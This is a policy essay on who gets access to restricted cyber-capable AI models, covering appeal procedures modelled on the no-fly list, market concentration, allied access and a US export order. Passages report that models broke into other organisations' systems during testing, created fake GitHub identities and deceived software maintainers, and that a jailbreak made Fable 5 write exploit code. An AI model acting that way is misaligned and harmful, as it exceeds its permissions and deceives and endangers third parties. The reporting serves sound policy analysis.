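The US no-fly list bars people from flights to, from, within or over the United States. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs, maintains it as part of a larger terrorist watchlist. Agencies nominate people, and the center adds them to the no-fly list if it reasonably suspects that they pose one of four kinds of terrorist threat. The government doesn't notify them, so they may first learn that something is wrong when an airline won't let them board.

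Before 2015, travellers could complain to the Department of Homeland Security, but the department would not tell them whether they were on the US No Fly List. Ten people sued in 2010, according to *Kashem v. Barr* (Fisher, 2019), a federal appeal court's opinion in the case. The trial judge's opinion, *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al* (Brown, 2014), held that the procedure violated their right to due process. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that represented the plaintiffs, reports that the government then told seven of the group's original clients they could fly.

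The government introduced a new procedure in 2015. Travellers on the list can get a letter confirming their status and, if they ask, a second letter naming the criterion that applies to them. The second letter may summarise the unclassified evidence. The traveller can reply, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) makes the final decision, which a federal appeal court can review. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice Regarding Revisions to DHS TRIP Procedures* (2015) limited this procedure to "U.S. persons", meaning mainly citizens and permanent residents.

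The lawsuit therefore won travellers notice and a different final decision-maker, but the government can still give them little explanation. It told one of the remaining plaintiffs only that it had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of a trip to Yemen in 2010. It gave the trial court further classified evidence that the plaintiff could not see. In 2019, nine years after the lawsuit began, the appeal court found that the new procedures were good enough for the four remaining plaintiffs, or that any failings had not affected the outcome. It did not decide whether the procedures would be good enough in other cases.

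Other travellers have since had similar trouble. Fahmi Moharam wanted to know why he was on the list so that he could argue for his removal, but the government gave him only a "sparse statement", according to Wilkins (2025), writing for the federal appeal court in Washington.

Even a secretive procedure corrects many listings. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, examined about 20,000 complaints that US persons made between December 2021 and September 2023, of which 289 concerned the watchlist. Officials removed 88 of those 289 complainants from the list and moved nine to a less restrictive part of it. Another 21 had never been on the list, and officials had confused them with somebody else.

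So the complaint led to some correction in 118 cases, or about 41%. This is not the watchlist's error rate, because people who complain may be more likely to have a good case, and officials may have been right to list someone whose name they later removed when circumstances changed. But the figure suggests that rechecking a file can help even if the applicant never learns what is in it.

Far fewer people reached the stages at which the government gives reasons. In the same period, nine people on the no-fly list asked for more information. Officials moved one to a less restrictive part of the watchlist, and the other eight cases were still open at the end of the period. One person made a final appeal and stayed on the list. These numbers are too small to show whether giving reasons improves the results, but they show how slowly a case can move without a firm deadline.

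Deadlines are especially important after an emergency. After the failed bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, officials added people to the no-fly list without any information that those people were personally involved in terrorism. The Congressional Research Service reports that officials took more than two years to finish reviewing those additions. A developer or government that cuts off a whole group of AI users in a crisis should set a date for reviewing each case.

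A lawsuit can also prompt a review. Under an informal policy, when someone who has complained about the watchlist also sues, the Threat Screening Center gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any new information that could affect the person's status. Some people may then come off the list before a judge rules. This helps people who can afford a lawyer, but a fair procedure should not require a lawsuit.

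### Whether reasons would teach attackers how to pass

Governments and developers have a serious objection to explaining refusals. The FBI's general policy is not to tell people whether they are on the terrorist watchlist, because a suspect who finds out might change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. Similarly, an AI developer that told a criminal which device or payment method looked suspicious would help the criminal prepare a better application.

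The objection to giving reasons applies to only some of them. A developer reveals nothing new by telling an applicant that a passport photo was blurred, a company registration was too recent or a tier excludes individuals, because its public guidance already lists those conditions. It has a much better case for withholding the signals it uses to spot false identities, as does a government for withholding details that could expose an informant.

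A criminal who can apply repeatedly can also learn from the decisions themselves, by changing one detail each time and seeing what works. A developer that withholds reasons but allows unlimited attempts loses some of the protection that secrecy was meant to give, while honest applicants still have to guess what went wrong. Giving reasons and limiting attempts could be fairer and safer.

When part of the reason for a refusal is sensitive, the decider can give a redacted summary. De Mooy would allow only narrow redactions for national security, and argues that companies regulated under export controls already get written explanations and appeals. A summary is useful only if the applicant can answer it. An applicant can't answer unspecified "concerns" about their research, but if they learn that a reviewer doubts the origin of three vulnerability reports, they can supply the correspondence.

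When a useful summary of the secret evidence would reveal too much, a lawyer with a security clearance can see the evidence and argue for the applicant without telling them what it is. Britain uses such lawyers, called special advocates, in some immigration cases. The advocate can point out that a source is unreliable or that the evidence concerns someone else with a similar name. But the advocate generally can't ask the applicant about the secret evidence, so an innocent explanation that only the applicant knows may never come up.

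Independent reviewers have the same difficulty, though they can reverse the decision. A judge who reads a classified file can see that it contains very little, but may not realise that one of its facts is wrong. Most cyber applications would not need such measures. The decider could give ordinary reasons to nearly everyone and save cleared advocates for the few refusals that rest on intelligence.

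### How Chebet would fare with each decider

Suppose Faith Chebet, the independent Kenyan researcher, applies to Anthropic for Defense Access, and a reviewer mistakes her published exploit code for criminal work. Anthropic emails her the decision but doesn't promise to explain it. If she wrongly guesses that her identity document was the problem, she may use her next application to prove who she is. Only Anthropic can reverse the decision, but she could ask for a reference from a software maker she has helped.

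A court would probably not order Anthropic to accept her unless the refusal broke a contract or a law such as a ban on discrimination. If software alone had made the decision, Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 might entitle her to ask Anthropic to reconsider, but that right would be hard to enforce against an American company. Her best option might be to apply to OpenAI, if Daybreak is available in Kenya.

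Suppose Chebet starts a small testing company and a developer wants to include it in the preview of a new model, but American officials object. The developer might tell her only that the preview is full, so she might never learn that the government was involved. Unless the developer defied the government, she would have to persuade the officials to withdraw their objection without having seen it or knowing who they are.

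An American court would probably be little help. The officials may have made only an informal request, which is hard to challenge, and foreigners outside the United States generally can't rely on its constitutional right to due process. One discouraging precedent is *Ege v. Department of Homeland Security* (2015), in which an Emirates pilot who believed he was on the no-fly list asked for a meaningful chance to be heard. The D.C. Circuit dismissed his case for lack of standing. Chebet would have better prospects under a statute like the one behind the Federal Select Agent Program, which lets refused applicants appeal in writing and then go to court.

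Finally, suppose a professional body starts certifying individual researchers and refuses Chebet because it can't confirm two of the flaws she says she found. It could safely tell her why, since the reason wouldn't help an attacker. She could then send the software makers' replies, and a panel of other members could overturn the refusal within a few weeks.

Courts in Britain and the United States sometimes require professional bodies to follow their own rules and treat applicants fairly, especially when people need the body's approval to work. A judge would be more likely to order the body to reconsider than to award the credential. Chebet would therefore have the clearest route to a correction with a credentialing body, but only if someone creates one with a good appeal procedure. Even then, a developer could refuse her for its own reasons.

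### When every developer relies on the same refusal

If every developer required the professional body's credential and the body wrongly refused Chebet, no developer would give her access, and she probably could not get the mistake corrected by any of them.

The terrorist watchlist has this effect on a large scale. Agencies use it when they consider passports, visas, security clearances and firearm purchases as well as flights. The Fourth Circuit (2025), another federal appeal court, revived a case brought by Long, a truck driver. The government had taken him off the no-fly list during the case, but he argued that his place on the wider watchlist had led the TSA to deny him credentials relevant to his work.

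A correction has to reach everyone who relied on the mistake. Homeland Security can give travellers a seven-digit number to enter when they book tickets, so that airlines and officials don't confuse them with someone on the watchlist again. A credentialing body could give applicants who win an appeal a record for developers to check, or notify the developers directly. Developers would also need to agree to reopen applications they refused because of the error.

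A refusal is harder to challenge if several bodies control connected lists. Saad bin Khalid, an American citizen, challenged his place on the terrorist watchlist. Removing him from it would automatically have removed him from the no-fly list too, and only an appeal court could set aside the TSA's order keeping him on the no-fly list. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) therefore ruled that the trial court had no power to give him a remedy on the watchlist. In a separate ruling that month, written by Pillard (2026), the appeal court declined to remove him from the no-fly list.

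Judge Pillard disagreed with the watchlist ruling and warned that it left citizens in a "legal limbo", according to Tampa Free Press' *Court Bars Watchlist Challenge While No Fly Status Stands*. Chebet could face the same problem if a credentialing body and a government recorded refusals on a shared register. The body's appeal panel might clear her, but she still couldn't use the models if only the government could remove her name.

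## Established companies and the concentration of capability

A company that gets a restricted model early can fix its software before attackers have a comparable model, and it can build products around the model before its competitors get access. Decisions about access therefore affect competition, even when whoever makes them cares only about security.

### How vetting can favour large firms

Early access is most useful to firms that can act on it immediately. A bank with a hundred security engineers can start scanning its code on the first day, while a clinic with one part-time technician may never find the time. Security companies benefit most because they can protect their own systems and sell what they learn.

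The cost of qualifying favours large firms too, because much of it doesn't depend on a firm's size. Suppose a company spends $40,000 a year on gathering evidence, replacing API keys and keeping its testers certified. That is 0.004% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion, but 8% for a testing firm that earns $500,000. Liability is also harder on small firms. If they have to cover OpenAI's liabilities for misuse, one dishonest employee could bankrupt them.

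A "trusted" label can bring in more customers. A hospital choosing between two security companies might take one's trusted-partner status as a sign of quality, even if officials chose that company because it protects a lot of infrastructure.

How much large firms benefit depends partly on who decides. A developer may favour companies it already does business with. Companies with lobbyists and former officials on their staff can approach a government more easily, and if the government's decision binds all developers, a small firm it excludes can't turn to another one. A professional body usually publishes its requirements, which helps newcomers, but its members might support higher fees or harder audits that keep competitors out. Small firms would probably do best with public criteria and a credential that several developers accept, because they would pay for the checks only once.

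### Who got access first

Large companies dominated the first lists that developers published. Ten of the eleven partners that Anthropic named for Project Glasswing were major companies, and the other was the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. OpenAI's first list was similar.

Access then broadened, but neither company has published a breakdown by organisation size, so outsiders can't tell what share of the places went to small organisations or how many of those places included the most capable models.

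Mosk's study of software flaws gives the best evidence that early access changed who did the work. The companies Anthropic chose for early access disclosed more flaws, while independent researchers reported fewer in those companies' code. Users may well have been safer as a result. The study doesn't show whether the chosen companies also won customers from their rivals.

### The framework that only some companies have seen

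The US government gave large AI developers a different kind of head start when it showed them its unpublished framework for reviewing new models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading AI companies attended a White House meeting about the framework on 4 August. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the briefing. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the administration planned to share the details only with companies that take part.

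This secrecy harms both small developers and small customers. A start-up that trains its own model can't tell whether the government would want to review it, and a regional bank that wants early access to somebody else's model can't tell how to become a trusted partner. Even the companies at the meeting apparently left without clear definitions of some basic terms, but they at least had a chance to ask officials about them.

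The government left open-weight models out of the framework, which could help or hurt the companies that make them. They avoid a review that might delay a release, which could help them catch up. But some of them told Fortune that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". The benefit is more certain because skipping a review saves time immediately, while the harm depends on whether buyers such as banks and federal contractors start to ask for reviewed models.

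On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories warned that a framework shared only with the largest AI companies "may unduly influence market structure". They feared this would give those companies too much influence over their regulators and entrench the use of their models. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted it to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules.

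The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which lean conservative, as well as Public Citizen and Common Cause. These groups disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, so it is hard to dismiss the letter as a pretext for more regulation or for less. But the signatories warned of a possible harm and gave no example of a small lab that had lost business. One would have been hard to find, because the framework was only a month old and few people had read it.

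Other critics tried to force the government to publish the framework. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that congressional Democrats pressed the White House about it in October, when it was still secret.

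### Help for small defenders

Developers have tried to offset these advantages with money. Anthropic's commitment helps small defenders less than its size suggests, because Glasswing participants could use the credits and some of them are among the richest companies in the world. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment is better targeted, since it gives priority to organisations with little money for security.

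Money can't solve a shortage of staff. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledged that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run advanced cyber models themselves. The company planned to reach them through intermediaries, such as large security vendors, firms that manage security for clients and programmes supported by CISA, the US civilian cyber agency.

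This is a sensible way to protect a small hospital, which needs its systems repaired more than it needs access to a model. But it also sends the hospital's business to whichever security companies have access, which may disadvantage small security companies.

Small providers can apply for access, but the requirements are restrictive. If Faith Chebet, the independent Kenyan researcher, started a testing company, Anthropic's route for small firms would require her to wait a year and hire someone before applying for Red Team Access. Anthropic also asks for recent client work, which is especially hard for new firms to get because clients may prefer a competitor that already has the model.

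### Protecting the most users first

Developers can defend their early lists by pointing out that large vendors maintain the software most people depend on. OpenAI gave priority to companies whose defensive work could protect "thousands or millions of downstream users", such as cloud companies and major security platforms. Suppose a developer can support only one more user this month. If it chooses the maker of an operating system on 100 million computers, one repair could protect all of them, whereas a clinic's repair to its own network would protect only the clinic's 50 computers. The clinic would also benefit from the vendor's repair if it runs that operating system.

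This argument is persuasive for the first weeks, when places are scarce and a newly discovered ability is spreading. But it supports choosing participants by the importance of their code, which doesn't always match the size of the company. Volunteers maintained Log4j, a free software component with a flaw that exposed companies around the world in 2021. A developer that wanted to protect the most users would make such maintainers among the first to get access and pay for the staff they need to make repairs.

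The argument also justifies an order of access, but not a lasting advantage. Once a large vendor has scanned and repaired its main products, the public benefits less from extending its exclusive access to the model. The number of people who use a bank's software also does not justify letting the bank use the model for other commercial purposes.

A vendor's patch protects customers only if they install it. Hospitals often run old software and misconfigured networks, which the vendor can't fix remotely. A policy of protecting the most users first still needs a second stage for organisations like these.

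### The case against concentrating capability

A restricted model also gives those with access power over people who are not their customers. A company or agency can use a model that finds flaws in widely used software to learn how to break into other people's systems. Any restriction leaves a few institutions with such abilities, always including the developer, which also makes many of the decisions about who gets access.

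*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the American foreign-policy think tank the Stimson Center, argues against this arrangement. It says that restrictions work only briefly, because other developers will soon build models with the same abilities. Meanwhile, it argues, restrictions concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies, with less transparency and competition, and draw attention and money away from cybersecurity. It points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027 while tightening control over models. It also argues that officials can use access controls to discipline companies they dislike as well as to protect the public.

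The think tank would put resilience first. It wants governments and companies to speed up repairs, strengthen infrastructure and support open models, which outsiders can inspect and run privately. It concedes that temporary restriction "may have been the right choice for Mythos", but worries about the precedent it would set.

The argument about wasted resources is the weakest part of this case. Nobody has shown that the money saved by dropping vetting would go to CISA or to software maintainers. Restriction and repair can also support each other, since Glasswing partners used their restricted access to find and fix flaws. But the Stimson Center is right that vetting alone does not speed up repairs, which had become the bottleneck for Glasswing by May.

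The harder choice is whether to concentrate a dangerous ability or spread it. Open models reduce the power of Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, but they also give criminals the same tools. The Stimson Center accepts that risk because it considers the spread inevitable. Even if the spread is inevitable, restricting access for a few months could be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

### The NSA as a judge and a user of models

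The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models, and the agency also wants to use those models, so its two roles can conflict. In August Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, told a conference that the NSA wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Access could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government systems or testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

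The NSA was already experimenting with Mythos by then. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Anthropic has also placed about six engineers at the NSA, according to Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. It is unconfirmed whether the NSA has used Mythos to attack anyone.

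There is a good case for giving the agency access. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and defence (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). An agency that protects military networks needs to know what attackers may soon be able to do, and rival states are unlikely to delay using such models.

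But an agency that benefits from early access has a reason to set the threshold low, so that more models qualify. Intelligence agencies may also want some flaws to stay unrepaired because they can use them for spying. An official choosing trusted partners could hesitate to admit a company that would fix a flaw the agency could exploit. There is no public evidence that the NSA has acted on either motive. Himes wanted the Commerce Department to have a role in AI policy too. Letting a civilian agency decide which models are covered would separate that decision from the agencies that want to use the models.

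### What restrains companies, states and professional bodies

| Institution | What it could do wrong | What restrains it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Use its model, or its control over access, against rivals | Criminal and competition law, public criticism, customers who can leave | Outsiders rarely see how its own staff use the model |
| Government | Spy or attack without justification, or punish opponents | Surveillance law, courts, legislators, terms in suppliers' contracts | Secrecy hides abuses from people who could object |
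| Professional body | Favour its members or exclude newcomers | Its own rules, courts, competing credentials | Competition does little if developers accept only one credential |

Public criticism restrained Anthropic in June. When it released Fable 5, it told users whenever a safeguard moved their request to a weaker model, except when it suspected them of using Fable's outputs to train another model. The Stimson Center reports that AI researchers accused the company of misleading users and hampering open-source research. Anthropic apologised and made the hidden safeguards visible two days after the release. Criticism worked quickly because Anthropic had disclosed enough for outsiders to object, but it would not work against a misuse that nobody outside the company knew about.

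A state has more power than a company but also more formal limits. Kosiba said that people at the NSA would "double-, triple-check" its use of AI for compliance with the law, but that is an internal check by the agency that wants the results. Courts are more independent. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

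Contracts can add limits that the law doesn't contain. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials said in May that a planned contract with Anthropic would bar the use of its model on Americans' data, and that the White House wanted other companies to sign similar contracts. The planned contract also left out the Pentagon's earlier demand for "any lawful use". A supplier can therefore restrain a government if it is willing to lose the business. This protection is fragile because a government that dislikes the terms can look for a more compliant supplier, and a June national security directive requires agencies to buy from several.

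Concentration of capability is less of a danger with professional bodies than with developers or governments. A body such as CREST can misuse its power to approve or refuse people, but it doesn't need the model to do its job. Whoever chooses the users would be easier to trust if they had nothing to gain from using the model themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and the NSA all have something to gain, but a professional body might not, as long as its member companies didn't control its decisions.

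Trusted institutions can also cause harm by accident. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each disclosed that one of their models broke into another organisation's systems during testing. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm had misconfigured the test, which gave the model internet access.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, had similar trouble. Nolan reported that in July AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while it was evaluating Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and deceiving software maintainers. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and it attributed the actions to a few connected behaviours. The organisations that had this trouble would pass almost any check on applicants, so vetting would not have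 prevented the incidents.

The US framework apparently includes some protection against misuse during a review. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the government would store models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs. Logging how a developer's own staff use its models would be just as useful, especially if an outside auditor could read the logs.

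### How long the advantage lasts

The power that comes with a restricted model lasts only until others can get something similar. Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can withdraw them after release or ban a user who runs a private copy.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, provides the most direct measurement of the gap between open and closed models. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, an open model from June, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

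The longer attacks are weaker evidence because AISI has fewer of them. Its method also probably underestimates the open models slightly, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. But AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in ability in April's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A later government test suggested that open models still trailed the leading American ones. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, according to TechInformed. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. But the testers judged K3 able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" without human help, once someone had directed it and given it network access. Open models may therefore endanger small organisations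 well before large companies, although large companies got the restricted models first.

Estimates of the gap in general ability vary more. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Public tests may overstate open models' ability if the questions were in their training data. The gap in hacking ability could therefore be longer than comparisons on familiar tasks suggest.

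The gap between open and closed models can be short in one capability even if it is longer in others. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Firefox's developers publish repairs in the browser's source code before users receive the update, which reveals where the flaws were. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

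### Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking scores

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. The company had found that the model got better at exploiting flaws during training, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the training data and to security tasks in later training. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

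Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen. A version trained without the cut solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The older K3 solved only 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

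The removal therefore lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, while the rest of its training had raised it by far more. Moonshot made the model somewhat less dangerous, but publishing the weights lets anyone with enough hardware use it for the kind of exploit work that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly reserve for approved organisations. Someone with the weights could probably also restore some of the lost ability by training the model on security material again.

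Moonshot argues that open weights should not push hacking ability beyond what already exists, and says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That is consistent with a short gap between open and closed models, but the test is Moonshot's own, so its scores can't be compared directly with the government's. The test also measures how well the model exploits known flaws, not how well it finds new ones.

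With the weights, Chebet could use K3.1 Pro to check whether a flaw is exploitable without asking anyone for permission. Open models can also be cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with the closed model Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model got less far. An attacker whom Anthropic had refused would benefit from the same prices.

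### What a gap of months means for careful procedures

If an open model matches a restricted one after four to seven months, any time a defender spends waiting for approval uses up part of that period. The table compares this gap with how long several procedures take, some of them from other fields.

| Procedure | Length | Share of a four-month gap | Share of a seven-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
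| Anthropic's target for Defense Access | 2 days | 2% | 1% |
| Anthropic's target for Red Team Access | 14 days | 11% | 7% |
| US government access before trusted partners | Up to 30 days | 25% | 14% |
| Time allowed to file an appeal in the Federal Select Agent Program | 180 days | 148% | 85% |

The 30 days are a loss only if the developer would otherwise have given partners the model sooner, and the government may use that time to find risks. Delay is more clearly a problem during appeals. A security researcher who wins access to a restricted model after six months may find that open models are already as capable, whereas a scientist who wants access to anthrax can wait, because the bacterium will be just as dangerous next year.

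Careful procedures can still work if they examine people and organisations in advance, because a researcher's identity and record of reporting flaws don't change when a developer releases a new model. A professional body could take two months to check these once, and each developer could then decide within days whether the researcher should have its latest model. This check would remain useful for several generations of models. So would a successful appeal, because it would restore the researcher's standing for the next release.

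The advantage from any one model expires, but Anthropic and OpenAI can renew theirs with each release. If the same companies and agencies always get the newest model several months before everyone else, their lead is permanent in practice, even though no single restriction lasts long. A review of who gets access therefore shouldn't be postponed just because the current model will soon be obsolete.

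Restrictions should also loosen as open models improve. Once attackers can download an equivalent model, refusing defenders access no longer does much to stop attacks, but it still slows the defenders down. Anthropic let all Fable users search for vulnerabilities in September, five months after it restricted Mythos Preview. A developer could make such changes predictable by testing the best open models every few months and announcing in advance what result would lead it to lift a restriction.

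That schedule might not suit biology. AISI tested only hacking and warned against applying its results to other abilities, so a four-month gap in cybersecurity is no reason to expect the same gap in pathogen design. Vaccines also take much longer to develop and distribute than software fixes, which companies can release within days. Whoever controls access in biology might therefore reasonably keep a restriction after open models have begun to catch up, if it still delays some dangerous users.

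## Access for allied and excluded countries

Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so defenders abroad who want their restricted models depend on a foreign company and its government. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's two newest models without warning. Until then, access abroad had depended mainly on which countries and institutions each company chose to deal with.

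### Which countries got access first

AISI, Britain's government testing institute, was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. EU authorities were still waiting for access in May, and The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the White House had concerns about sharing the model more widely.

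By contrast, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new cyber model. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the company's discussions with the EU, made the offer in writing. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI had also started contacting member states. The week before, Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

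The two companies answered to the same government but treated the EU differently, so Anthropic probably had some freedom to choose. It may also have preferred Britain for reasons unrelated to alliances. AISI has experience testing such models, whereas developers hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it regulates them, as RUSI points out.

In late May Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get Mythos. But Anthropic and ENISA still had to agree on how the agency would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

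On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries and said it intended to reach many more. It didn't name the countries, so outsiders can't tell which regions it left out. Press reports have identified only a few foreign members, including NATO.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

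The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. The department had sent Nvidia such letters about selling chips to China. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the June order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model. The law firm reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

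Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the danger. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

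Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had an interest in minimizing the problem, and the government has not published its own analysis. But if these results are right, the order denied British and Canadian defenders a capability that a Chinese model already had.

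The order also didn't fit the problem well. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so even if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, Americans could still have used the jailbreak. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials were also worried about military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries. Nationality is more relevant to that worry, but the worry doesn't explain why the order covered close allies. The government probably targeted foreigners because export law gave it power over them, while recalling the model for everyone would have needed a different legal basis.

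Anthropic obeyed but objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard generally would stop nearly all new releases. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### How the suspension ended

Allies had little influence over the order. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU also negotiated with the White House. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order there.

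On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, all of them American. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick's letter set conditions, which Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had agreed to tell the US government about malicious activity, to look for security risks and deal with them, and to help with standards for later models. The department kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

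Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. This affected users in every country, although only the US government had demanded a fix.

Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It announced no equivalent promises to other governments. Foreign Glasswing members had to wait longer than Fable users because Anthropic was still working with US officials on giving those members Mythos 5.

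Another suspension could be harder on foreign users. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company can now identify its American users, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. American customers would keep their access and have less reason to press for a quick end to the suspension.

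The order also harmed companies with staff in several countries. Legion, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued the US government, alleging that losing access to the models had significantly damaged its business.

| Body | Before the order | In September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Tested an early version of Mythos | Had tested Mythos 5, but reportedly had not received Mythos 5.1 |
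| ENISA (EU) | Had an offer, with the terms unsettled | Was testing Mythos 5 for defensive use, without access to 5.1 |
| NATO | Reported member of Glasswing | Reported member, but the version it could use was not public |
| Other foreign Glasswing members | Anthropic had announced places in more than 15 countries | No published list of who had which version |

The Next Web counted ENISA among the bodies the order cut off, but the agency had been offered access and did not yet have it. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so some foreign partners may have kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

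Anthropic could favour Britain over the EU in the spring, but in June its preference made no difference. The order shut out AISI's foreign staff along with everyone else's, even though AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

### How other governments responded

The European Commission first objected that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", though its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the models raised serious security concerns (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch".

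On 1 July Regnier said the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it sought Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). By then, however, OpenAI had also limited its next model, GPT-5.6, at the US government's request. Dealing with two developers therefore gave the EU a fallback, but it would have helped more if one of them had been outside the United States.

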